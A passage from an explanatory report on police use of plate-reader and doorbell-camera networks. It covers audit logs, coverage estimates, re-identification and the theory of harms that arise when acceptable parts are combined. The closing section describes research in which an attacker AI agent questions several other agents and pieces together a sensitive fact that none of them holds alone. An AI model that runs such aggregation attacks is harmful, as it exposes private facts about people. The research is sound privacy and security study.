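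The back door may have come about because the departments joined National Lookup, which takes ticking one box in the settings, at a time when Border Patrol could use it. Flock may also have given Border Patrol access in some other way. The records did not include the National Lookup setting, so the researchers couldn't tell which. They found that the official lists of sharing partners were unreliable. The list for police in Renton included no federal agency and nobody outside Washington, but Border Patrol had searched Renton's cameras. The list of networks shared with Renton's own officers included 91 organisations, but their searches covered as many as 6,511.

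Flock Safety replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that every customer has complete control over sharing and that Flock never shares data without the customer's knowledge or permission. The company complained that the researchers had not contacted it, and said it had removed federal agencies from National and State Lookup months earlier.

That last point rather undercuts the first, because Flock could remove federal agencies only if they had access. A department that ticked the box had technically given permission, but it may not have known that Border Patrol was among those searching. In August 2025, after journalists in Colorado found similar searches, Flock had admitted that it "communicated poorly" about its federal pilot programme. Stanley (2025), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, also pointed out that Flock's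 default contract gives the company a licence to share the data.

Flock Safety now states that sharing with federal agencies is off unless a customer turns it on, one agency at a time. If that works as described, federal agencies can't search a customer's cameras without the customer's permission, but a local officer with legitimate access can still run searches for them. The problem isn't limited to Flock. Tee Sannon of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington said in Axios' *Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* that an agency with a different supplier could still share its data.

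Sharing only within the state seems to have helped limit immigration-related searches. Mount Vernon and Olympia police did so, and their audits showed no searches that came from Border Patrol or mentioned immigration. Lynnwood police also listed only Washington partners. Border Patrol did not search their data, but other agencies ran some searches for immigration-related reasons.

### A search in Texas for a woman who had an abortion

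A log entry can reveal a lot about a search, but finding out what happened takes more than the log. On 9 May 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, looked up a woman's car in Flock and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* first reported the search later that month, using logs from several places. The entry appeared, for example, in the audit of the police department in Prosser, Washington, a state where abortion is legal.

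The sheriff, Adam King, told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his office wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock Safety repeated this account in June and called other versions false. It wrote that the woman was a missing person and "never under criminal investigation".

EFF then obtained the incident report and a sworn statement by the lead detective. According to these documents, the woman had taken abortion pills about two weeks before her partner reported her. Deputies opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus" and collected the partner's photographs and the envelope the pills had come in. About two and a half hours after the partner's call, the sergeant searched a week of data from 17,684 cameras. A second search, which found her car in Dallas, covered a month of data from 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks. Flock was then advertising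 roughly that many cameras nationwide.

The detectives also asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, and the prosecutors said Texas law did not allow it. When she came to the sheriff's office a week later, they questioned her about the abortion and read her text messages. They learned only afterwards that she had come to report her partner for choking her and holding a gun to her head. He was later charged over the assault.

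Some evidence supports the sheriff's version. The sergeant wrote in a report that officers at the house had mentioned a large amount of blood, and that he was worried the partner had hurt her and her children. But he wrote it in June, almost a month after the search and about a week after the story broke, and the detective didn't mention any blood in the statement. Flock still called the facts "ambiguous at best" in its 2026 reply to EFF.

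Flock's claim that the woman was never under criminal investigation is wrong, because deputies opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors about charging her. The sergeant's own motive may be ambiguous, since he could have been worried about her while his colleagues were building a case.

### How far to trust the logs

The reason field is the weakest part of this evidence because it contains whatever the officer chose to enter. The ACLU reports that officers got searches approved with reasons like "investigation" and "hehehe". Flock later replaced the open text box with a menu, but an officer can still pick an acceptable reason that is false. EFF classed about 20% of the reasons it reviewed as vague. If that share holds for all 12 million searches, about 2.4 million entries don't usefully indicate why the officer searched, compared with the hundreds that mentioned protests. EFF's counts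 therefore probably understate how often police ran protest-related searches. Some of the flagged searches were legitimate, so the counts could also overstate wrongdoing.

Officers who misuse the system for themselves have even less reason to be candid. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of nearly 50 cases in which police were charged with or accused of using the cameras for unauthorised purposes, many of them to follow partners, former partners or relatives. An outside researcher would struggle to spot such searches in the logs, but someone inside the department may do better. In August 2026, police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of misuse that included searching for friends and family, and said that Flock's audit function had revealed it.

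That only works if somebody looks. Five Washington cities refused to give the university researchers their network audits on the grounds that their police had never reviewed them, so the audits were not public records. (Flock has since announced that every police customer must use a tool that flags unusual searches.)

The logs are also a partial sample, because they come only from agencies that released them and cover periods that don't always match. By 2026 Have I Been Flocked had collected about 243 million logged searches, roughly 20 times as many as EFF had studied. According to EFF, San Jose's cameras alone were included in 3,965,519 searches in just over a year, all by California agencies.

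Future studies may have less log data to work with. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that some departments had released logs without blacking out the plates, exposing the targets of active investigations. van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* quotes a company email saying that, in response, network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the free-text reason. Flock said it was concerned about investigations and officers' safety. That concern was real, but outsiders had used those fields to find the Texas search. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reported that by January 2026 a police intelligence centre near Houston was also advising officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons.

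EFF's findings also don't give a fair picture of ordinary police work, because EFF searched the logs for troubling words and its findings don't include a breakdown of the other searches. Most of those may well have concerned stolen cars, robberies and missing people. Even a full breakdown would show only what police were looking for, not whether they found it or whether that helped.

Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, claims that Flock assists in more than one million solved crimes a year. No one can confirm or refute this from the logs alone. Someone would have to follow a sample of searches into the case files and judge whether police would have solved those crimes anyway. The Brown University shooting illustrates the difficulty. It is Ring's main example of its own usefulness, but Rankin and Lauer note that police also used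 Flock's cameras in that search.

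## Measurements of coverage, crime effects and public opinion

Search logs record what police look for in a shared network, but they don't measure how much of an ordinary person's day the cameras capture. This is especially hard to measure for doorbells because Ring keeps its customers' locations private, so researchers have had to count the cameras without that information.

### Counting doorbells

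In 2019, reporters examined the network traffic of Neighbors, Ring's local safety app, and found hidden coordinates attached to every post. Gizmodo's *Ring’s Hidden Data Let Us Map Amazon’s Sprawling Home Surveillance Network* describes how they collected about 65,800 posts from the previous 500 days, looked at nine square miles in each of 15 US cities, and located up to 20,000 cameras. The Los Angeles area had 5,016, or about 560 per square mile, and the Denver area had 1,788. In Washington, DC, the shortest walk from one school to a soccer field less than a mile away passed at least 13 cameras.

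These are mostly undercounts, since a camera appears only if its owner posted a video during those 500 days. But Ring said the coordinates mark the incident, which isn't always at the owner's address, so an owner who posted about two places could show up as two cameras.

Dan Calacci, then a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was building a much larger map from the same kind of data. A preview given to Gizmodo showed 440,000 cameras in more than 1,800 counties, based on every Ring video posted to Neighbors since 2017. *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* (2022), the finished study by Calacci and colleagues, maps doorbell camera use across the continental United States. It also estimates which features of a county predict how much its residents use Neighbors, using spatial regression to account for the tendency of neighbouring counties to resemble each other. A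 closer analysis of Los Angeles found that a neighbourhood's racial make-up had a significant effect on how often people posted.

That finding is about posting rather than camera ownership, so a street full of doorbell cameras whose owners never post is blank on this kind of map.

*Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) looks for cameras in street-level photographs of 16 cities. It estimates that New York has about 10,100 outdoor cameras, and finds that cameras are concentrated in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to racial minorities, even after adjusting for zoning. But doorbell cameras are easy to miss in photographs taken from a car, so the study is better evidence about larger cameras on walls and poles.

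### A walk past forty houses

None of these counts measures the chance that a particular pedestrian appears in a usable recording. A simple calculation shows how much that chance depends on who can search the cameras.

Suppose a woman walks past 40 houses, and each has a 10% chance of holding a usable recording of her. The 10% is a made-up figure that allows for houses with no camera and cameras that missed her. If police can search all 40, they have about a 98.5% chance of finding at least one recording of her (1 − 0.9^40) and about a 58% chance of finding four or more, which would be enough to start plotting her route.

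If the cameras stay the same but police can see only what owners agree to share, and one owner in 20 agrees, each house's chance of supplying a recording drops from 10% to 0.5%. The chance of at least one sighting falls to about 18%.

| Owners whose recordings police can search | At least one sighting | Four or more sightings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.5% | 58% |
| Half | 87% | 14% |
| One in five | 55% | 0.8% |
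| One in 20 | 18% | 0.005% |

The cameras recorded the same walk in every row, and only the access rule changed. The route also disappears much sooner than the single sighting does. With half the owners taking part, police will still probably find her somewhere, but they are unlikely to find her four times. (One owner leaving the full pool makes almost no difference: the chance of a sighting goes from 98.5% to 98.4%.)

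This arithmetic assumes that the houses are independent, so that finding her at one does not change the chance of finding her at the next. Houses on real streets are not independent, because neighbours copy each other's purchases or the council subsidises cameras for a whole area. Heavy rain can also spoil every clip at once, and someone on the far pavement may be out of range of all the houses on one side.

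Suppose that on half of all streets each house has a 20% chance of recording her, and on the other half no house can. The average chance per house is still 10%. But if she stays on one street, picked at random, the chance of at least one sighting falls from 98.5% to 50%, because half the time no house on that street can record her.

Owners' willingness to share isn't independent either, because more of them will probably help after a shooting like the one near Brown University than after a parcel theft. A sharing rate of one in 20 might be too low for a murder and too high for a parcel theft.

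### Cameras that move

Cameras on vehicles can cover far more streets than the same number of cameras on houses. O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets*, worked out how many streets a group of taxis would cover in a day if each carried a sensor. They had air pollution and road quality in mind, not people. Their formula is close to the forty-house calculation:

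$$C \approx 1-\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{i=1}^{N_S}(1-p_i)^{B N_V}$$

Here $C$ is the expected share of street segments that at least one taxi drives along, $N_S$ is the number of segments, and $N_V$ is the number of taxis. $B$ is the average number of segments a taxi covers in a day. The popularity of segment $i$, $p_i$, is its share of all taxi visits. The term $(1-p_i)^{B N_V}$ is the chance that every taxi misses segment $i$, just as $0.9^{40}$ was the chance that every house missed the walker.

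The model closely fitted ten sets of taxi trips from nine cities. In Manhattan, ten taxis picked at random covered more than a third of the street segments in a day, and 30 covered more than half. MIT News' *Taking a city’s pulse with moveable sensors* reports that covering 85% takes over 1,000 taxis, because they keep converging on the same busy streets.

O'Keeffe and colleagues counted only street segments that at least one taxi in their data used, so "half the streets" means half of those segments. This makes little difference in Manhattan, where taxis used 91% of all segments. In Beijing they used only 49%, so covering half of the counted segments means covering about a quarter of all segments.

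A street also counts as covered if one taxi passes once in a day. That may be enough to find potholes, but a person is on a given stretch of pavement for perhaps a minute, so one pass a day would probably miss them. Covering streets more often takes many more vehicles. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) cites an estimate that covering half the squares of a city grid within an hour would take about 1,700 taxis in Beijing and 1,900 in Shanghai.

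Robotaxis could cover more, since they sense the traffic around them and a company controls their routes. In *RoboSense*, Wang and Feng (2026) simulated a five-by-five grid of city streets in which a robotaxi observed every vehicle on its own 80-metre stretch of road. Robotaxis that simply took fast routes observed about 10% of all vehicles when they made up 2% of traffic, about 25% when they made up 5%, and about 42% when they made up 10%.

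Wang and Feng then had the software choose routes partly for what the cars would observe. At 10% of traffic, the robotaxis observed up to 53% of vehicles, but their trips took longer. More surprisingly, coverage also rose when the software could choose only among shortest-distance routes, from about 42% to 46%, and the average trip became about 5% quicker because better traffic data led to better routing. If that holds outside a simulation, an operator could watch more of a city without slowing its passengers down. But the simulation measured only traffic and didn't try to identify anyone.

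Drivers buy dashcams for their own reasons, much as residents buy doorbell cameras. In *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery*, Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) obtained 25,232,608 New York images from Nexar, a dashcam maker that blurs the people in them, to find out what an authority could learn despite the blurring. They first trained software to find food trucks, since many of the city's street vendors are immigrants who work without a permit. Labelling the training images took four hours and training took 44. A single graphics processor then searched all the images in 36 hours and flagged 196,183 of them.

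The researchers compared the software's higher-confidence detections with the places where the city had recorded food truck violations. The median distance from a violation to the nearest detection was 127 feet. This is suggestive, but with so many images of a busy city, many random street corners would probably also be close to a detection.

In a second test, the researchers asked an off-the-shelf AI model whether each of 500,000 images showed a cyclist with a box on their back, and used the answers to map where food delivery workers gather at lunchtime. About 70% of the positive answers were right. That accuracy is too low for accusing anyone but high enough for deciding where to send officers. Blurring protects a face in a single picture, but it does not prevent either of these searches, because neither needed a face.

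### From a sighting to a person

A few sightings can be enough to pick one person out of a very large group. The best-known measurement, by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues in 2013, used 15 months of phone location data on 1.5 million people. As Franchi and colleagues recount, four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them, meaning that no one else's record matched all four. The points were fairly coarse, giving only the hour and the nearest phone mast.

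The percentage depends on the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that more points raised this only to about 80%. Those figures cover only frequent callers, who were 37% of the city's mobile users. People who rarely call leave fewer points to match. De Montjoye's group later used a statistical model that generates realistic location records for populations of any size, and found that the risk is still high when the population is as large as a country's (*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*).

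Four clips from one short walk all fall within the same hour and the same few streets, so by the standard of the phone study they amount to roughly one point. Four useful points would be more like a walk to work on Monday, a clinic on Wednesday, a friend's house on Friday and a place of worship at the weekend. The phone study's results therefore can't be combined directly with the forty houses to conclude that a walker has a 58% chance of being identified.

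Phone records are also already linked, because every location point carries the same phone's number. Before doorbell clips can be linked, someone or some software has to establish that they show the same person, which is why critics worry so much about face recognition. Plate readers avoid this difficulty because the plate number links the sightings.

Even after singling out a record, police need another source, such as a vehicle register or a bank, to put a name to it. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Kierston & KierstonBench*, tested whether AI models can do this linking. They simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, with 74 plate readers and the phone, bank and official records that the residents' daily lives would produce. They divided the records among 15 simulated organisations with no shared identifier for people. For example, a model had to look up a plate number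 from the camera records in the vehicle register, then use the owner's social security number to search the banks' records.

Most of the 16 models failed, identifying people without enough support from the records. A few of the most advanced solved most of the tasks and declined to answer when the evidence was too weak, but some common deceptions still misled them. The simulated records all come from one consistent set of events, so real ones would probably be harder to link. However, each task had a 20-minute limit, which suggests that the time an analyst needs to link records may not protect people's privacy for much longer.

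### Effects on crime

Ring has claimed that crime fell 55% in a Los Angeles neighbourhood where it tested its doorbells. *The Spy Next Door* (2021) contrasts that claim with a follow-up that had weaker results and an inquiry covering 40 police departments that found no evidence that the cameras had reduced crime. The report is by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against police surveillance.

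A company's figure from one pilot is weak evidence, partly because neighbourhoods are small. If break-ins on a few streets fall from 11 one year to five the next, that 55% drop could easily be luck. A neighbourhood may also get cameras just after an unusually bad year, and crime would probably have fallen without them. The null result also has a weakness, because a police department that doesn't track which cases involved doorbell video can't supply evidence either way.

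The footage may still help police solve crimes it didn't prevent. Friedman and colleagues, who had access to Ring's internal figures for their 2021 audit, found that the most common reasons for police requests were thefts from vehicles (25%), shootings (16%) and thefts from homes (11%). Vandalism made up 4%, and in 15% of requests the crime was unclear.

In the part of 2021 that the audit covered, nearly 2,000 police agencies sent over 20,000 requests and downloaded less than 100 hours of video. The auditors estimated that this was fewer than 8,000 clips, assuming 45 seconds each. On that estimate, at least 12,000 requests, or 60%, led to no download. Owners had sent many more videos than police downloaded, but Ring would not let the auditors publish the number. Officers could watch clips without downloading them, so some requests that led to no download may still have helped. But the system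 deleted any clip that police hadn't downloaded within 30 days, so detectives would probably have downloaded clips that were useful as evidence.

For plate readers, the more relevant measure is the *clearance rate*, the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by arresting someone. Flock's count of solved crimes in which it assisted can grow just because police search for more plates, even if the clearance rate stays the same. The cleanest test would be to switch cameras on first in randomly chosen districts and compare those districts with the ones still waiting.

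*Surveilling Surveillance* mentions earlier research suggesting that surveillance cameras help to prevent and investigate crime. That research concerns cameras in general and may not apply to doorbell cameras, which mostly film a front path rather than likely targets of theft, such as the cars in a car park.

### Public opinion

Posts on Neighbors give some idea of how camera owners see the strangers they record. The Los Angeles Times' *Cameras, cops and paranoia* (2023) analysed a random sample of the posts that reached the Los Angeles police. More than 30% described no criminal activity, even when the user had filed them under "crime". Some described people "checking cars".

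*The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* combined an analysis of the posts' topics with a survey experiment, and found that users actively present the people in their videos as criminal or suspicious. It also found some evidence that residents of white Los Angeles neighbourhoods bordering non-white areas use the app to police who belongs there. Gizmodo counted 519 explicit references to people being black and 319 to people being white in its dataset of 65,800 posts. Most posts didn't mention race, and the counts are hard to interpret without knowing who walked past the cameras.

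People who post are not typical even of camera owners, and the people in the videos have no equivalent place to give their side. A poll could reach both groups, but the result would depend heavily on the wording. Someone who agrees that "police should be able to use doorbell video to solve crimes" may be picturing a neighbour handing over a clip of a burglar, but the statement also covers police searching every camera on the street. In the forty-house example, the chance of finding the walker is 18% in the first case and 98.5% in the second. A better question would specify who decides whether police see the video, and would ask people to answer once as the camera's owner and once as the person walking past.

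## Why acceptable parts can form a harmful whole

Someone can approve of a neighbour giving police a clip of a burglar and still object to police searching every camera on the street. Although both cases involve the same doorbells and the same police, these views are consistent under *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who shares what with whom, and on what terms. A clip that is harmless on a homeowner's doorbell can therefore become harmful once it is in a police database.

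### What changes between the porch and the police

Bit by Bit's *Privacy* quotes Nissenbaum's description of privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information" rather than secrecy or control over one's own data. In its example, many patients wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their medical records with another doctor, but would mind the doctor selling those records to a marketing company.

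Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes an information flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and *transmission principle*, the terms on which the information passes. Nissenbaum (2013) lists consent, sale, confidentiality and "with a warrant" among these terms. Changing any of the five elements can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) summarises Nissenbaum's view that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". On this view, the woman who walks past twelve doorbells still has privacy to lose, even though she is in a public place. A neighbour may notice her and mention that she walked by. But most people would object if the neighbour logged her every walk for a year and gave the log to the police, even though anyone on the street could have seen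 each walk.

Here is what happens to one clip of her if an owner sends it to the police and they pass it on:

| | On the porch | After a police request | After another agency asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The doorbell | The owner | The local police department |
| Recipient | The owner | Detectives investigating a break-in | An officer working on something else |
| Subject | The woman | The woman | The woman |
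| Type of information | A stranger walked past | A possible witness or suspect was near a crime | One point in a record of her movements |
| Terms | The owner's settings | The owner's choice, which is final | The department's rules on sharing |

The video is the same in all three columns, but the type of information changes because each recipient has other records to compare it with and a different reason for watching it.

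This doesn't make every police use of a clip wrong. People have long expected witnesses to help after a shooting, and an owner who sends in a clip is acting much like a witness. Contextual integrity is less helpful where people haven't yet settled what to expect, as with much of what doorbells do. An owner and a passer-by can use Nissenbaum's five parameters to identify what they disagree about, but they still need another way to decide who is right.

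### A chain of lawful steps

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, build on contextual integrity to define a *compositional privacy harm*. They set three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful by itself.
2. Each step is necessary. If someone had removed or changed any one of them, the information would not have reached the point where it did harm.
3. Together, the steps carry information out of its original setting, against the norms of that setting or a law that protects the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

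The paper's main example is a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. The survivor confides in a chatbot about the cancer returning, with its memory feature switched on, and later asks it to help fill in an insurance form. The chatbot's draft answers don't mention cancer, but they include regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk. The form, which the survivor submits, is the only thing that passes between the two companies.

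A similar chain could start with a doorbell camera. Suppose a man attends an evening meeting for recovering alcoholics in a church hall, and a doorbell across the road records him going in. The same night, someone breaks into cars on that street. Police ask residents for footage, and the doorbell's owner sends the clip. It doesn't show the thief, but the department keeps it in the case file. A year later, the man applies for a job with the sheriff's office in the next county. An officer doing the background check obtains the file, recognises him and rejects his application.

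If the law allows each of these steps, the first condition holds. The second holds because the officer would not have seen the clip if the doorbell had missed the man, the owner had ignored the request, or the department had deleted the clip or refused to pass it on. The third holds because people at such meetings expect anonymity, and the man lost a job. The "original setting" here has to mean the street and the hall, not a conversation, because the man never shared anything with the doorbell. The owner was helping to catch a thief and the department was helping another agency, so neither would have found anything wrong by reviewing only their own part.

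KC and colleagues contrast this with *cumulative* harm, in which each step adds some risk that a reviewer could notice and correct. Suppose instead that someone got the clip because the owner had never changed a weak password and the police had let staff share logins. The man might still lose the job, but an inspector could have found either fault without knowing about the other.

The definition doesn't fit every case of pooling. If one step broke the law, the first condition fails, and enforcing that law would have been enough to prevent the harm. The Yakima County sheriff's "ICE" searches were probably unlawful, while similar searches by police in other states may have been legal and so come closer to meeting the condition. Legal and illegal searches may affect the driver in the same way, but preventing the legal ones requires a new law.

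The second condition causes a less obvious problem. On a street with twelve doorbell cameras, two may have recorded the man entering the hall. If both owners send their clips, neither clip is necessary, because the officer could have used the other. Read literally, the definition then excludes the streets with the most cameras, where bystanders have the most to fear. A sensible fix is to treat "residents sent in clips" as a single step. KC and colleagues don't need this fix for their own example because it has only one path from the chatbot to the insurer.

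KC and colleagues also set aside cases in which one company combines data it collected from several sources, because European data-protection law already examines those. On that view, a clip that passes from an owner to a police department and then to another agency would be a hard case, but Google's old store of location records would not. Their argument concerns EU law, however, so American law may leave gaps in both cases. They also address what the law should recognise, and leave open which combinations cause the most serious harm in practice.

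### How small losses add up

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Analysts usually meet it by adding random noise. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, illustrates the need for it with the example of an employer who can see how many staff are receiving pre-natal care. If the total rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant, even though each total seems harmless on its own. With enough noise in each total, the difference between two of them no longer reveals her pregnancy.

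The limit has this form:

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[M(x)=y]}{\Pr[M(x')=y]}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

$x$ and $x'$ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, for example with and without the woman's walk. $M$ is the procedure, including the noise, that turns a dataset into a published result, and $y$ is any result it could produce. $\Pr$ means probability, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The fraction in the middle is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a result points to one dataset over the other. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how far this ratio can be from 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, every result is equally likely with or without her data, so nobody can learn anything about her from the result.

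Now suppose an analyst publishes $k$ results, and result number $j$ has its own limit $\varepsilon_j$. If the noise in each is independent of the noise in the others, the probability of a whole set of results is the product of the separate probabilities. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply too:

$$\text{combined ratio}\le e^{\varepsilon_1}\times e^{\varepsilon_2}\times\dots\times e^{\varepsilon_k}=e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_k}$$

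So the epsilons add across releases. With one release at 0.1, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 1.1. With 100 such releases, the total is 10 and the ratio can reach about 22,000. If an analyst initially sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the woman was on the street that day, one release can raise that to at most about 1.1 in 1,000, while a hundred could raise it to about 96%.

That worst case is extremely unlikely. Steinke proves that no smaller total is safe in general, using an example in which one person's data raises every one of $k$ counts by one. But the ratio reaches its maximum only if the noise in all $k$ counts is positive, which has probability $2^{-k}$. For 100 counts, that is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Smith (2025) shows in *Lecture 10* that if analysts accept a small probability that the guarantee fails, the limit on the loss grows only with the square root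 of the number of releases, so four times as many releases roughly double it. This result also covers an analyst who chooses each question after seeing the last answer, as an officer might when following someone from one camera to the next.

Doorbell clips aren't differentially private. A clear picture of the woman's face shows that she was there, so no finite epsilon applies. The 22,000 figure is therefore not an estimate for any real street. The result is still relevant because each differentially private release reveals almost nothing by itself, far less than a video clip does, yet a hundred of them may reveal a lot.

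### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Computer scientists found a stranger version of the problem in systems that handle secrets. *Noninterference* is a test of whether secret inputs can affect what an outsider sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer devised it for deterministic systems, whose outputs depend entirely on their inputs. Let $s$ be any sequence of secret and public inputs, let $p(s)$ be the same sequence with the secret inputs removed, and let $L(s)$ be the public outputs that follow from $s$. A system passes if, for every possible $s$,

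$$L(s)=L(p(s))$$

An outsider then sees the same thing whether or not anyone entered a secret.

Many systems are partly unpredictable, so researchers widened the noninterference test to cover them. In one version, an outsider who watches the public events must never be able to rule out any sequence of secret inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting systems that each pass a widened test can produce a combined system that fails it. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a later report that McCullough co-wrote, has a small worked example.

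Machine A receives secret messages and sends others at unpredictable times. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal, then a public message showing whether the total number of secret messages it had received and sent before the signal was odd or even. An outsider learns nothing about the incoming messages from this, because one extra outgoing message would have flipped the answer. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

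When the two machines are connected, each one's outgoing secret messages go to the other, and A's stop signal goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange five messages and nobody else sends any, both output "odd". But if A also receives one secret message from outside, its count is six and it outputs "even", while B still outputs "odd". Anyone who sees the two outputs differ knows that a secret message came in. The unpredictable messages hid the inputs when each machine ran alone, but they no longer do because they now change both counts equally.

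The example depends on the outsider knowing how both machines work and seeing both announcements, and on messages going both ways. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when there is no such feedback. Designers can also choose a stricter test. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called *restrictiveness*, which systems keep when they are connected. Roughly, a secret input must not change how a system responds to the next public one. Machine B breaks this rule because a secret message just before the stop signal changes its announcement. For deterministic systems of the kind Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness is the same as their original test, so the problem comes from the widened tests.

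*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) examines several of these properties and finds that most survive when one system sends output to another, but often fail when the second also sends output back. *Separability*, under which secret and public activity don't affect each other at all, survives in both cases. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) finds that a condition enforced by practical programming tools, including Jif and JSFlow, can fail when two programs that satisfy it run in parallel. Groups of AI agents may have a similar weakness, which researchers can test by experiment.

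Doorbells mostly send video one way, to the operator, and don't exchange secret messages. They also aren't designed to hide who walked past, since owners buy them to find out. The differential privacy result therefore fits a street of doorbells better than McCullough's does, because each camera reveals a little and the amounts add up. McCullough's result disproves the more general assumption that a system must be safe because every part of it passed a safety test.

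### Costs to people who made no choice

Economists use the word *externality* for a cost or benefit that a decision has for someone who had no part in it. In an invented example, a video doorbell is worth $50 a year more to its owner than it costs, and 100 people who often walk past would each pay $1 a year not to be recorded. The owner keeps the doorbell, although it costs the others $100 a year in total, because the passers-by can't easily find each other and make a joint offer. Benefits can spread too, since a whole neighbourhood is safer if one resident's clip helps catch a gunman. But the owner has little reason to weigh the harms or benefits to other people.

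*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models online platforms that learn about one user from another user's data. Once other people have revealed most of what a platform could learn about a user, she gains little by protecting the rest, so she will sell it cheaply. The price of data falls too low, and people share more than is good for them as a group. Competition between platforms doesn't solve this and may make it worse. Informed consent may not be enough either. In the model in *Privacy and personal data collection with information externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019), a monopoly collects too much data even though consumers fully understand what they are agreeing to.

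The people in these models are customers, who can refuse or ask for a better price, but a bystander can't do either. *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* argues more broadly that other people's behaviour can undermine someone's privacy however carefully she manages it. The woman on the pavement could switch off every location setting on her phone and still be recorded by twelve doorbell cameras.

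The reasoning that explains why data is too cheap also applies to camera owners. On the walk past 40 houses, each owner can truthfully say that withdrawing their camera would hardly change the chance that police find the woman at least once. This excuse is weaker when police want to follow her, not just find her. The fortieth house adds about two percentage points to the chance of four or more sightings, because the later houses help fill in her route.

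### When checking the parts is enough

If only the owner can search a doorbell's recordings, nobody can search a whole fleet of doorbells at once, so checking each doorbell separately covers nearly all the risk. The remaining risk is that police can collect clips door to door and combine them by hand, but this takes officers' time on every street, and each owner can refuse.

Checking the parts can also be enough when each person appears in only one of them. OpenDP, a project that builds differential privacy software, explains in a lecture on counts that if an analyst splits people into groups that don't overlap and publishes a noisy count for each group, the privacy losses don't add up, because adding or removing one person changes only one count. This could work for counts of the residents in each house, but not for counts of people walking past each house, because the same woman would be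 in all twelve.

Where people do appear in many parts, someone can set a total budget for the whole fleet and divide it up, but each part then needs much more noise. Suppose each of 100 doorbells publishes a count of passers-by, and the total epsilon must not exceed 1. Each count gets 0.01, which by Steinke's formulas requires noise with a standard deviation of about 141 people. A single count that used the whole budget would need noise of only about 1.4 people. An error of 141 might not matter at a busy railway station, but it would make the count useless on a residential street.

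The budget also has to cover every operator whose devices record the same person. If two companies each keep to a total of 1, the limit for someone who appears in both companies' data is 2, even if neither company knows about the other. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) proposes a related principle for regulators, *composition awareness*. Roughly, a regulator who allows two kinds of release should also be prepared to allow both together and be able to put a meaningful limit on the combined risk.

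Police searches for a particular person can't use noise in this way, but they could still be limited to fewer cameras. If an officer may search only five of the 40 houses, chosen without knowing which have footage of her, the chance of at least one sighting falls from 98.5% to 41%, and the chance of four or more falls from 58% to about 0.05%. But an officer who can keep repeating the search on five more houses will soon have searched all 40, so the limit has to apply to all searches for one person combined, including those by other officers.

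## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have used groups of AI agents to test whether parts that are acceptable alone can be harmful together. These agents are language models that can act on their own, such as by querying a database or messaging another agent.

### Harmless answers that add up

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several agents a table of records that revealed little by itself. An attacker agent questioned the other agents one at a time and tried to work out a sensitive fact that was in none of the tables.

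In one scenario, an attacker named Alice wants to know who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Her own travel notes list flights by employee number. She asks one agent how those employees paid, another for their names and departments, and another whether a manager approved the trips. By matching the answers by employee number, she learns that Jane Smith from marketing took Flight 702 on a company voucher with Manager B's approval. Each agent answers an ordinary question about its own table. Alice needs every answer because nobody else holds the same records, so the scenario meets KC and colleagues' condition that each step in a compositional harm be necessary.

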